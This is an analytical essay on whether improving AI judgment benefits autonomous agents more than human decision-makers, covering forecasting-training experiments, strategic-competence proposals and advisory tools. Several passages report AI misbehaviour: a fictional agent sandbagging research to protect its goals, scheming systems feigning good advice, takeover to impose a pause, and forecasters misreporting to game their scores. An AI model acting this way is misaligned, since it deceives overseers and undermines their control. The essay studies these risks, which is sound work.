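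TasteVal offers some support. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's efficiency with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and found that the two rose closely together. They add that developers may not yet be training for experimental taste directly, in which case the improvement is a by-product of general progress. But the relation was not constant, since efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before December 2025 and with every 4.6 points afterwards. Planning experiments that can be scored quickly is also very different from planning strategy between governments. On philosophical arguments, which have no such score, METR found that models with very high general capability still did worse than people.

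If Goldhaber is right, agents will probably pull ahead in the relative sense, because they will acquire judgment with or without better training signals. But in the counterfactual sense, a signal that teaches models what they would soon have learned anyway adds little to S₁ − S₀. It also adds little to U₁ − U₀, unless it helps people in a way that general progress does not.

Goldhaber thinks there is such a thing. In the same reply, he says that shared, trusted ways of finding the truth need deliberate work on validation, auditing and institutions. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, he imagines governments that all consult advisers they have reason to trust and so find agreements that none could reach alone. He admits such advisers may take much longer to build than smarter ones.

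### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's essay, whose examples mostly predate large language models, argues that tools will lose to agents even if both start with the same skill. Part of the argument concerns speed. Suppose a person accounts for a share h of the time that a decision takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

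If h is one half, making the machine 10 times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and no machine can more than double its speed. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for a human loses to one that does not.

In chess, better machine judgment first helped teams of people and computers, then left the person with little to add. When "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, began, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, decided more and more games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

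The argument is strongest where decisions are quick, frequent and easy to score. A merger, by contrast, takes months of legal and regulatory work, so removing a two-hour board meeting saves almost no time, while a bad merger can ruin the company. Boards may still come to seem slow if agents begin to negotiate with each other in minutes.

Gwern also argues that agents learn and reason better because they can act on their own learning process. Suppose a program must find the point on a scale from 0 to 100 at which a material cracks, to within about one unit. It needs on the order of 100 tests if it picks points at random, but only about seven if it uses each result to halve the remaining range. AlphaGo reached professional strength at Go by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman only by playing games and learning from the results. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering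 questions, so Gwern concludes that, given enough data, the best agent is always at least as good as the best tool.

This is a good argument for letting an AI system choose what to read, which searches to run and how long to think, but a weaker one for removing the board. A system can do all of those things while preparing a memo and still leave the purchase to a vote. It would then have most of the freedom that Gwern thinks intelligence requires, but it would still be a judgment-support tool because people make the decision.

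*Tools want to become agents* describes how even this arrangement could break down. If a company asks an AI tool for the best plan given the company's resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let the tool act. The board would still make that decision, but it might make no further decisions on the deal.

People could also have a say in only some decisions. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual roles by treating people as one form of support for an agent. The agent drafts an answer, estimates the probability that help would materially improve it, and asks for help if that probability passes a threshold. The paper proves that a rule of this form asks as rarely as possible for a given rate of missed opportunities. In tests on medical diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and database questions,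 the method asked for help much less often than a model that decided for itself when to ask, with a similar or lower rate of missed opportunities. As the agent's judgment improves, it asks for help less often, unless the people improve too.

### Where developers would put the gain

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. The prices in TasteVal fit this. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 was for chip time. The other $182 or more was for using the models, far more than a company would pay to have the same model write a memo. The customer still saves thousands of dollars compared with hiring an expert. But TasteVal covers only one kind of work, and a large bill doesn't necessarily mean a large profit, so these prices make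 it plausible that AI companies would earn more from agents but don't establish it.

AI companies also have a use for such agents. If better taste saves as much time as faster chips, a company that spends billions of dollars on computing has good reason to want it. Jaffe and Sherburn entered their estimate into an economic model of AI research. When AI systems directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress became self-sustaining across most of the estimate's plausible range. When a third of the money still went to human researchers, this happened in only the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. They call these calculations naive extrapolations, but the results illustrate why a company might prefer to automate its researchers completely instead of using AI to advise them.

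The incentive is probably real, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a new signal than it seems. Improving agents' judgment does not make advisers' judgment worse, since both usually run on the same model. Finnveden's second filter also applies here. If a developer with this incentive would have found the signal itself a few months later, agents get it only a few months sooner when an outside group publishes it first.

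### Equal access, unequal gain

An adviser and an agent that share weights have access to the same skill, but that skill can improve final decisions by different amounts, because an agent acts on its own conclusions, while a person has to understand and believe an adviser's before acting on them.

Suppose a new signal corrects 10 of a model's recommendations in the set of 100 mergers. An agent that follows its own recommendations gets 10 more decisions right. If the board finds five of the corrected recommendations too strange to follow and repeats its old mistakes in those cases, it gets only five more right. D is then −5, even though the board and the agent use the same model.

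A different signal could reverse the result. Suppose a model is right about 70 of the 100 mergers, including only 10 of the 20 whose outcome depends on the managers involved. It writes about all 100 with equal confidence, and the board always follows it. Training then teaches it to flag those 20 and changes nothing else. The board, which knows the managers, decides the flagged cases itself and gets 14 right instead of 10, raising its total to 74. An agent that must decide all 100 alone still gets 70, so D is +4. In practice the agent might use the flags to look for more information, which would reduce the difference. If it asked the board instead, it would no longer be working alone.

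TasteVal cannot show which example is closer to the truth, because it compares AI working alone with experts working without AI advice. Adding a group of experts who see Opus 5.5's proposals before choosing each experiment would show how much AI advice helps people.

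## The case for wanting agents with better judgment

Some people would welcome better judgment in agents even if agents gained more from it than people did. They expect AI systems to make or shape very important decisions, including how to build later AI systems. They worry most about a technically excellent agent that cannot tell when a project is a mistake.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, expects that people will find it harder and harder to compete without leaving decisions to AI. Its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* therefore considers nearly complete deference, in which AI systems would develop their own successors, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. Redwood thinks handing over would be safest when AI is only slightly more capable than it needs to be to automate safety research and strategy. An agent in that position would have to judge many things that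 no automatic check can settle.

### An AI system that advises against its own improvement

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026), Wei Dai suggests that an AI system with enough strategic competence, meaning skill at choosing long-term plans when the stakes are high, might recognise that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous to continue. In this process, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. The system might see that it is not good enough at philosophy, strategy or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It could then persuade people to pause, or help those who already want a pause to arrange one.

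The plan suits someone who is fairly confident that AI systems near human level are aligned but worries about later, more capable ones. Superintelligent systems may be much harder to align, and people may get important philosophical questions wrong along the way. The near-human system has to notice that these problems are unsolved and help people stop in time, but it does not have to solve them itself.

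David Manheim had proposed that AI systems refuse to do research that makes AI more capable. Wei Dai objects that the systems may not be good enough strategists to refuse, as with the many human researchers who still do such work. He adds that a company would treat refusal as a fault and could probably remove it with ordinary training. Dai instead proposes that people deliberately train AI systems to be better strategists. Those systems would then argue for a worldwide pause and advise people on how to achieve one.

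Such a system would be partly a judgment-support tool, because people would still decide whether to pause. But it would also bring up the subject unprompted and try to change people's minds. Both require strategic skill of its own, so the plan depends on better solo performance. Goldhaber mentions that Anthropic has raised a similar possibility in a blog post, that models may be wise enough not to attempt recursive self-improvement.

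### Strategy and philosophy

Wei Dai used to put more hope in making AI systems better at philosophy. He reasoned that aligned systems would want to help people align the next generation, but would by default be too bad at philosophy to do it well. He now thinks this may be too hard to fix.

Good strategy can partly make up for weak philosophy. Suppose a company is about to create a billion digital copies of people, and nobody knows whether a copy has the same moral standing as the original. A good philosopher might settle the question. A good strategist who couldn't settle it would still see that a wrong answer could be terrible, and would recommend waiting. Someone with good philosophy but poor strategy could answer the question correctly and still make disastrous plans.

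High-level strategy and philosophy are both hard to train because developers get little or no feedback from reality and have to depend on human evaluations. Wei Dai nevertheless expects strategy to be easier. People have a clearer idea of what good strategy is than of what good philosophy is. High-level strategy also differs only by degree from simpler kinds that are easier to train. For example, developers can train a model on the outcomes of thousands of simulated negotiations, and some of what it learns about anticipating an opponent might carry over to talks between governments. It is hard to think of similar exercises that would lead a model to the right view of utilitarianism.

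The argument depends on how much of the trained judgment carries over to tasks with less feedback. Models in TasteVal became less efficient when they could no longer see their scores, which gives some reason for doubt, although that test was small. A plan for a pause would get even less feedback, since a successful pause leaves no direct evidence of the disaster it prevented.

Wei Dai put a related difficulty to Goldhaber. AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and they excel at games, mathematics and programming because developers can supply that data. If good judgment in other fields requires more efficient learning, the method that provides it might make AI more capable at everything. Goldhaber said developers could avoid this by paying for much more data and feedback on good reasoning about vague questions, or by building systems around existing models to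 get better reasoning out of them. He was enthusiastic about the first option but had no ready example of it.

### If the agents are not aligned

Wei Dai's plan requires the near-human systems to be aligned already. Otherwise they could use their better strategy to take over more easily.

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this condition is. Let q be the probability that the systems are aligned. Suppose strategic training lowers the chance of a catastrophe by b if they are aligned and raises it by c if they are not. The training reduces the overall risk only if

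q · b > (1 − q) · c

or, rearranged, if q is greater than c / (b + c). If b is 10 percentage points and c is 20, people must be more than two-thirds sure that the systems are aligned. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But if a skilled enemy does more harm than a skilled adviser does good, even odds of alignment are not enough.

A system can also see the danger of self-improvement and draw a conclusion that is bad for people. One commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* guessed that an AI system could improve itself a great deal while keeping itself reasonably safe. Another pointed to the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional account of the next few years, in which a system called Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on research that could lead to its replacement. It keeps this up until it has learned how to make its successor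 loyal to itself. Agent-4 has the strategic competence Wei Dai asks for and uses it to protect its own goals.

Redwood Research likewise makes deference conditional on the AI systems not scheming, which means secretly working against people while appearing to cooperate. A good record as an adviser would be weak evidence that a system isn't scheming, because a scheming system would also have reason to give good advice until it had enough influence to stop.

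Even with aligned systems, the plan might have little time to work. A third commenter saw no reason AI systems wouldn't "breeze past" the level at which they understand the danger but cannot yet manage it.

### A double-edged blade

Wei Dai had written about this risk before he made the proposal, in a 2025 post about past mistakes in AI safety strategy. He said that making AI systems better strategists might be paramount, but called it a "double-edged blade", even more so than making them better philosophers. He thought improving people's own strategic thinking would be more reliably good, but saw no obvious way to do it.

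A commenter replied that developers could reduce the tradeoff by aiming for AI tools that make groups of people better strategists. The commenter admitted that the distinction sounds subtle but thought it would make a large difference to what developers do.

*AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists* illustrates that difference by advising developers to start from what a particular group of people does badly, instead of from what they could ask an AI system to do. A group may overlook important information, fail to find others who want the same agreement, or have no way to check that the others are keeping it. The developer then builds software to address that weakness, and the software may contain little AI. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* similarly proposes tools to give many actors a more accurate view of their situation. One of these tools would automatically analyze public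 information, making it obvious to everyone when somebody was acting out of self-interest.

Suppose several AI companies would each accept a pause if the others did. A developer who wanted better strategists might train a model to plan the pause and reward it when experts approved of the plan. That approval would measure how well the model plans on its own. A developer who followed the commenter's advice would build a system that looks for terms all the companies could accept, drafts rules for inspecting data centers and reports violations. The natural test of that system is whether groups reach better agreements with it than without it, which would measure how much it helps people.

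The reply omits where the tool would get its strategic skill. To identify which terms a rival will accept, a model has to predict how the rival will behave, and an agent could use the same prediction to exploit that rival. Putting the model inside a tool for groups leaves the decision with people, but the skill is still in the model's weights. The tradeoff shrinks only if much of the benefit comes from something other than this skill, such as shared records or inspections that all sides trust. That is plausible for a pause, where mistrust is a large part of the problem, but less so for the merger in the earlier examples, where the board mainly needs the right answer.

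Tools for groups can also do harm without agents. *AI for Human Reasoning for Rationalists* warns that better coordination can help companies form cartels or help a few people concentrate power. An actor with better foresight than its rivals can turn it into money or influence, then use those to improve its foresight further.

### Advisers that imitate wise people

Chris Leong's *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* covers how developers might give an AI system good judgment. He wants the AI to advise and people to act. Introducing *Wise AI Wednesdays*, his series on AI and wisdom, he writes that he is especially interested in advisers "as opposed to agents that act directly in the world".

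Leong prefers training models to imitate wise people. A developer would choose several people known for their wisdom and fine-tune a separate model on each person's writing and speech. Users could then consult several of these models and have them discuss a question. He compares this with rewarding answers that people rate as wise, training a model on explicit principles of wisdom, and using a more limited system that only picks suitable advice from a fixed collection.

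His main objection to reinforcement learning from human ratings is that the model may learn to work against its user. Preference rewards tend to favor advice that merely looks good. This problem is worse for wisdom, because people disagree about what wisdom is and may need years and many different situations to find out whether advice was wise. The wording of a question may also reveal what the user hopes to hear, which encourages sycophancy.

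Imitating a particular adviser is a safer target for the model. The worst it can easily learn is to convince people that the adviser would say something she would not. Developers can check for this by asking her or, if she is dead, by testing how well the model predicts writing of hers that they withheld from training. Leong also expects users to trust these models less blindly, because the models will often disagree with each other.

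The training signal in this scheme is how closely a model matches what a wise person said, so nobody has to wait for the outcome of a decision. But someone must choose the wise people, and the best candidates may refuse to take part. The models may be no wiser than the people they imitate, although Leong hopes that discussion among them will help. He calls his assessments "hot-takes" and offers no experimental evidence for them. He has since become interested in a wider range of methods but still considers imitation particularly promising.

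Imitation alone does little to favor people over agents, because an agent could consult the same simulated advisers before it acts. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong offers a better reason to expect a differential effect. He imagines people and AI systems making each other steadily wiser. The process could reinforce itself because wiser people are better at recognising good advice and seeing which assumptions to question. Human operators are part of the process, so he expects reckless groups to have more trouble starting it. He also thinks relatively weak models might be enough, since not all wise people have exceptional intellect. In that case, the work would do less to speed up AI in general.

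That essay dates from October 2024. Leong has since said he is deeply worried that a lack of wisdom might also be a key bottleneck for AI capabilities, in which case removing it would speed up the development he considers dangerous. The CRUX agents are consistent with this worry, since they made poor decisions despite executing well.

### Advice that nobody wants to hear

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to avoid models that warn against building more capable ones. Wei Dai expects that companies can train away a model's refusal to work, and if so, they can probably train away its warnings too. A commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* fears that developers will use reinforcement learning until AI systems are "very biased against accurate assessments of risk" from greater capabilities. Goldhaber has the same concern. This could be worse than failing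 to train strategy at all, because the agent might still be good at planning everything else.

Even if AI systems still give warnings after training, those warnings have to influence someone. The same commenter points out that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't get the world to coordinate. AI systems would differ from these people mainly by having more influence. The commenter therefore expects that in most futures where AI systems successfully refuse to improve themselves, they succeed only because they have taken over.

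Goldhaber is more hopeful that trusted advisers could bring rivals to an agreement, provided the advisers share enough of their methods for each side to trust the reasoning of the other side's adviser. If self-improvement is dangerous, all the advisers will then warn against it, and each government or company will know that the others have heard the same warning.

Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 10 and a joint race at 2. If only one races, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. A company that thinks the other will pause with probability p expects 10p from pausing and 6p + 2(1 − p) from racing. It does better to pause whenever p is above one-third, and advisers that both companies trust could raise p past that point. But suppose one company values racing alone at 12, perhaps because its own adviser considers the danger small. Racing is then better for that company by 2, whatever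 the other does. Both companies would pause only if good advice changed how that company sees the danger or someone enforced the pause.

People who want better judgment in agents differ from the other two camps over how far to trust AI systems and how people respond to advice. Finnveden, in arguing for tools, assumes that powerful people already want to avoid disaster and would act on a more accurate picture of it. Someone who agrees but does not trust near-human AI systems has good reason to build tools and little to make agents better strategists. Someone who distrusts agents and expects them to gain most from a better training signal for judgment will regard that signal as a danger. Wei Dai's plan requires confidence that these systems are aligned and that enough people will listen to them. Someone who trusts the systems but doubts that anyone will listen might be tempted to let the systems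 impose a pause themselves, which Wei Dai does not propose.

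## What rewards for forecasting have produced

These camps argue mostly about training signals that nobody has built yet, except in forecasting. When a model gives the probability of an event next month, nobody can quickly check whether the number is sensible, but the event later happens or doesn't. Since 2025, several research groups have used such outcomes to train language models, and their experiments are the best evidence so far of what a better reward does to judgment.

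### How resolved events become rewards

Developers can train a language model to forecast without waiting for events to happen, by asking about events that took place after its training text ends. A model whose text ends in June 2024, for example, has no information about the result of the November 2024 election, which its developers already know. They give the model a question and some news published before a chosen date. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability, and the known result determines the reward.

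The most common measure is the Brier score, which Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, define as

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25. Subtracting the score from 1 turns it into a reward.

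The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best, in expectation, by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² falls to its minimum of zero when p equals q.

A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance that a regulator will approve a merger has an expected score of 0.21 if she honestly answers 70%. Answering either 90% or 50% worsens it to 0.25. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between p and y, she would expect to lose 0.42 by answering 70% but only 0.30 by answering 100%, so training would teach a model to claim certainty.

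A single outcome gives little information about which forecast was best. Suppose a model writes four forecasts for one question, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, when the evidence supports 40%. If the event happens, the rewards are 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96. The training procedure subtracts their average, 0.70, from each and most strongly encourages the 80% forecast. If the event does not happen, it most strongly encourages the 20% forecast. The 40% forecast does best only on average over many similar questions, with a mean advantage of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for 20% and 60% and −0.10 for 80%.

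The training procedure can also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. A widely used method called GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by how much the rewards in the group vary. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the model produces two forecasts, 5% and 15%. In the nine cases out of ten where the event doesn't happen, the 5% forecast scores better by 0.02. In the tenth case the 15% forecast scores better by 0.18, so the two do equally well overall. Dividing by the variation makes all ten differences the same size. The 5% forecast then comes out ahead because it scores better in nine of the ten cases, and the model's forecasts drift toward zero.

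Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without it. One forecast was a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right.

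### Models that receive their evidence

In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and roughly 100,000 generated questions, with news headlines in the prompt. Before this training, the model had a Brier score of 0.215 on 1,265 later questions (lower is better). The trained model scored 0.190 when the researchers combined seven answers to each question, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. The market's prices, read as probabilities, scored 0.151.

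In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain. They trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions. A separate model, which could read later news but not the forecasts, determined how each event had turned out. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.22 to 0.10. On 500 generated questions, the Brier score improved by 19%.

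The untrained model's score of 0.247 is barely better than always answering 50%, which makes a large percentage improvement easier. But the trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times its size and scored 0.211. All the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the tool that generates the training questions.

A proper score encourages a model to report its confidence honestly, but it may give the model little reason to look for a better answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, found this with questions that have no list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. In their version of the Brier reward, a correct name given with 5% confidence earns just under 0.1, while a useless answer given with zero confidence earns 0. The model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time.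 Adding a full point for a correct answer reduced this to about 4% and improved accuracy without harming the Brier score. Their final model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 52,000 questions, had a better Brier score than OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

Evidence also affects how much a model learns. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model was scored on a scale where always answering 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. When it had research prepared in advance by other AI agents and a tool for building probability distributions, training raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8. Without the research and the tool, it gained only about 3 points.

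The trained model finished slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Its errors also differed from those of general models, so the best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model. This is some evidence that the training added information general progress had not already supplied. But most of these experiments raised smaller models to about the level of larger ones, and according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), AI already forecasts geopolitical events better than people do. Some of the improvement would therefore probably have come without this training.

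### Agents that do their own research

In these experiments the model could not search for information missing from its prompt. Newer work gives the model search tools and rewards the whole process, so it acts as an agent when gathering evidence, though its final output is still only a probability.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5 on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model had up to ten steps per question to search the web, read pages and retrieve economic data, and filters removed anything published after the forecast date. It then submitted a probability p and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y was 1 if the question resolved yes and 0 if it resolved no. On 265 later questions, calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, the share of questions answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%, and search attempts fell from 3.8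 to 2.25 per question.

Afifi and colleagues interpret the drop in searching as discipline, because the trained model repeated fewer searches after an empty or blocked result. But their filters blocked many pages, so the model may partly have learned that searching was unproductive in this environment. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) reports the opposite change in a small model trained to imitate a larger one's research. The small model's tool use rose from 1.4 to 3.7 calls per forecast, and its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%.

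The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 0.02 to 0.03 better than three other commercial models, and it cost around 5% as much as Opus. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the trained model. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had left out any that were nearly settled according to market prices, but those prices still scored 0.189. All the models came close to that score when they could see the prices. Opus 4.5 was also several versions behind Anthropic's newest models.

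One of their examples shows that a forecast can score well despite confused reasoning. With a forecast date of June 11, 2026, the trained model had to predict whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. It searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and listed what he might do "if elected 2024" as an open question. It gave a probability of 20%, and no meeting took place, so the forecast had an excellent Brier score of 0.04. Rewarding that score in training would have made such reasoning more likely.

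AlphaBet, the system of Ye and colleagues, gets more training out of each event. It revisits the same question on several dates before the outcome, searches the news available on each date and submits a new forecast, and the eventual outcome scores every one. In this way 1,028 events supplied 3,965 forecasting tasks. The underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air, chose the right outcome 41.6% of the time before training and 50.5% after. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (For questions with several options this score adds up the squared errors over all of them, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771.)

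Training on a single date per event reached only 0.668. Training on several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But AlphaBet still assigned the actual outcome only about two-thirds of the probability that the market did, on geometric average.

An agent can improve by finding better evidence or by drawing better probabilities from it. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained and the trained agent had found and gave them to several models that could not search. The Brier scores were:

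| Model that read the articles | No articles | Untrained agent's articles | AlphaBet's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every reader did slightly better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Replacing the untrained reader with AlphaBet, with the same articles, improved results by about 0.06, so roughly four-fifths of the total improvement came from how AlphaBet turned evidence into a numerical forecast.

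If people respond like these models, those who read only the articles get the small part of the gain, and they have to accept AlphaBet's probability to get the rest. A program that acts on the probability gets both parts automatically.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on live questions as they resolve. After eight days, its agents had improved in most subject areas, so an agent that runs every day could keep learning from outcomes.

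### From a forecast to a decision

A company wants to enter a new market. It can develop a product, license one, or buy a competitor. It asks a forecaster for the probability that each option would win a tenth of the market within three years, and the answers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6.

A board that reads these numbers still has to decide. It may choose the license because a director knows that the competitor's best engineers are about to leave, or because the purchase would put too much of the company's money at risk.

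A program needs only one more instruction, to take the option with the highest probability of success. It then picks the purchase and instructs the lawyers to make an offer. A slightly longer program can also account for cost. If success is worth $100 million and the options cost $5 million, $10 million and $35 million, the expected gains are $25 million, $40 million and $25 million, so the program chooses the license. The forecaster is the same in each case, and the added code is trivial.

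Designers of AI agents already use forecasts of what actions will lead to. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an existing system that pairs each possible action with its predicted consequences and a judgment of their value. The paper's own method uses such predictions as a training signal, and the trained agent then acts without using them.

The program's gain from better forecasts depends on which errors the training corrects. If the untrained forecaster had swapped its forecasts for the license and the purchase, correcting the swap would raise the program's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. As in the example of the 100 mergers, a board that follows only some of the recommendations gains less.

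But suppose the untrained forecaster ranked the options correctly and was only overconfident, giving them probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If training lowered these to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, a program that picks the highest number would still buy the competitor. The board would learn that its best option has a 40% chance of failing, and it might wait or look for a fourth option. Afifi and colleagues found their largest and most reliable gains in calibration and in how often the model answered. Gains in calibration help people more than a simple program, though a more careful program could also use them, for example by acting only above a certain probability.

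### Why forecasts about actions are harder to score

The company takes only one of its three options. If it buys the competitor, the 0.6 forecast can be scored against the outcome, but the 0.3 and 0.5 forecasts never can. An ordinary question, such as whether a regulator will approve a merger, doesn't have this problem as long as the forecast does not affect the answer.

Scoring only the chosen option also gives the forecaster a reason to lie. An honest forecast of probability q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for developing the product, 0.25 for the license and 0.24 for the purchase. If the forecaster reports 0.3 for developing the product and 0.1 for each of the others, a company that follows the highest number develops the product. This improves the forecaster's expected score from 0.24 to 0.21, and the two false forecasts are never scored. The forecaster would do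 even better by steering the company to an option that was almost certain to fail, because that outcome is easy to predict. The Brier score is proper for each forecast separately, but not when the forecasts determine which one is scored.

Developers could avoid this problem by training only on past decisions, which the forecaster could not influence. But past decisions can mislead in another way. Imagine that strong companies succeed 80% of the time and weak ones 30%, whatever they do. If six in ten companies that buy a competitor are strong, 60% of buyers succeed. If two in ten of the other companies are strong, 40% of them succeed. A forecaster that predicts 0.6 for buyers and 0.4 for the rest is perfectly calibrated and can score well. But a program that picks the option with the highest forecast would always buy a competitor, even though buying one has no effect in this example.

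Random choice solves both problems. If a company chose the highest-rated option 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, every option would have some chance of being tested. If the score for a rarely chosen option were then multiplied by 20, and the score for the usual choice by 1/0.9, honest forecasts would again earn the highest expected score. However, no board will buy a competitor at random, and the large multipliers would add noise to an already noisy reward.

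Some fields run randomized trials, in which researchers assign people to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so the difference between the groups measures the treatment's effect. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* tests how well language models predict these differences from descriptions of research projects. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect or the average effect in other papers. The trial results could also be used to reward forecasts about actions, although trials cover school programs and cash grants far better than mergers.

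Forecasts can also change the events they describe. A trusted prediction that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for the field, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats feedback between forecasts and outcomes as an open problem. The problem grows as forecasters gain influence, whether people or programs act on the forecasts.

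### Effects on agents and on people

No published experiment appears to have measured whether training on resolved events makes a model better at ordinary agent tasks, such as fixing software or running an office workflow. The closest evidence comes from Chandak and colleagues, whose training also improved calibration on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, but those tests only require a model to answer questions.

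A betting simulation in the 2025 paper by Turtel and colleagues comes closest to measuring action. A fixed rule bought one share in an event when the model's probability was above the market price and bet against the event when it was below. Over the 1,265 test questions, the rule earned $52 on total stakes of $433 with one trained model, $54 on $428 with another, and $39 with o1. It earned less with the untrained model than with the trained ones. Nearly all of the best forecaster's profit came from questions where the market probability was between 40% and 60%. Where the market strongly favored one outcome, that model's bets did no better than chance.

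This shows that training in forecasting can improve how well a model acts alone when the action is a bet on its own forecast. Even in betting, though, forecasting skill and returns are only loosely related. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) ranked models by accuracy, by calibration and by return on bets, and got three different orders. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models traded on their own, partly with real money, and their results differed sharply between two exchanges.

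Research on a related kind of prediction is more advanced. Some developers train agents to predict what their own next action will produce, such as the text a computer will display after a command. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains the same weights to predict results and to choose actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that a model practiced predicting results without using any tools and then gained 9.0 to 11.3 points on three agent benchmarks from outside the areas it had practiced.

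In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better prediction produces better action. They used a small model in a text game about household chores, such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. They trained one copy to predict the true result of each action and another to predict results taken from unrelated moments in the game. They rewarded a third copy at random, by coin flip. The untrained model completed 11.5% of tasks in a single attempt. The copy trained on true results completed 37.3%, the copy trained on unrelated results 34.6%, and the copy rewarded at random 30.4%.

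Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain. All three copies compared more options before acting and got stuck in loops less often, and correct knowledge of the game added only a little more. When Che and colleagues removed the list of permitted actions from the prompt, the copy trained on true results did worst of the three. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model in simple games are weak evidence about current agents, and predicting what a microwave will do is very different from predicting an election. But the experiment shows that comparing an agent before and after prediction training, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* does, cannot establish that better prediction caused the improvement.

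The evidence on human augmentation has a similar gap. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a paper about people who build forecasting bots, cites an earlier study whose title reports that language-model assistants improve human forecasting accuracy. That result would not show whether training the assistant on resolved events helps its users further, or whether they also make better decisions. No experiment seems to have given people forecasts from the same model before and after such training and compared their decisions.

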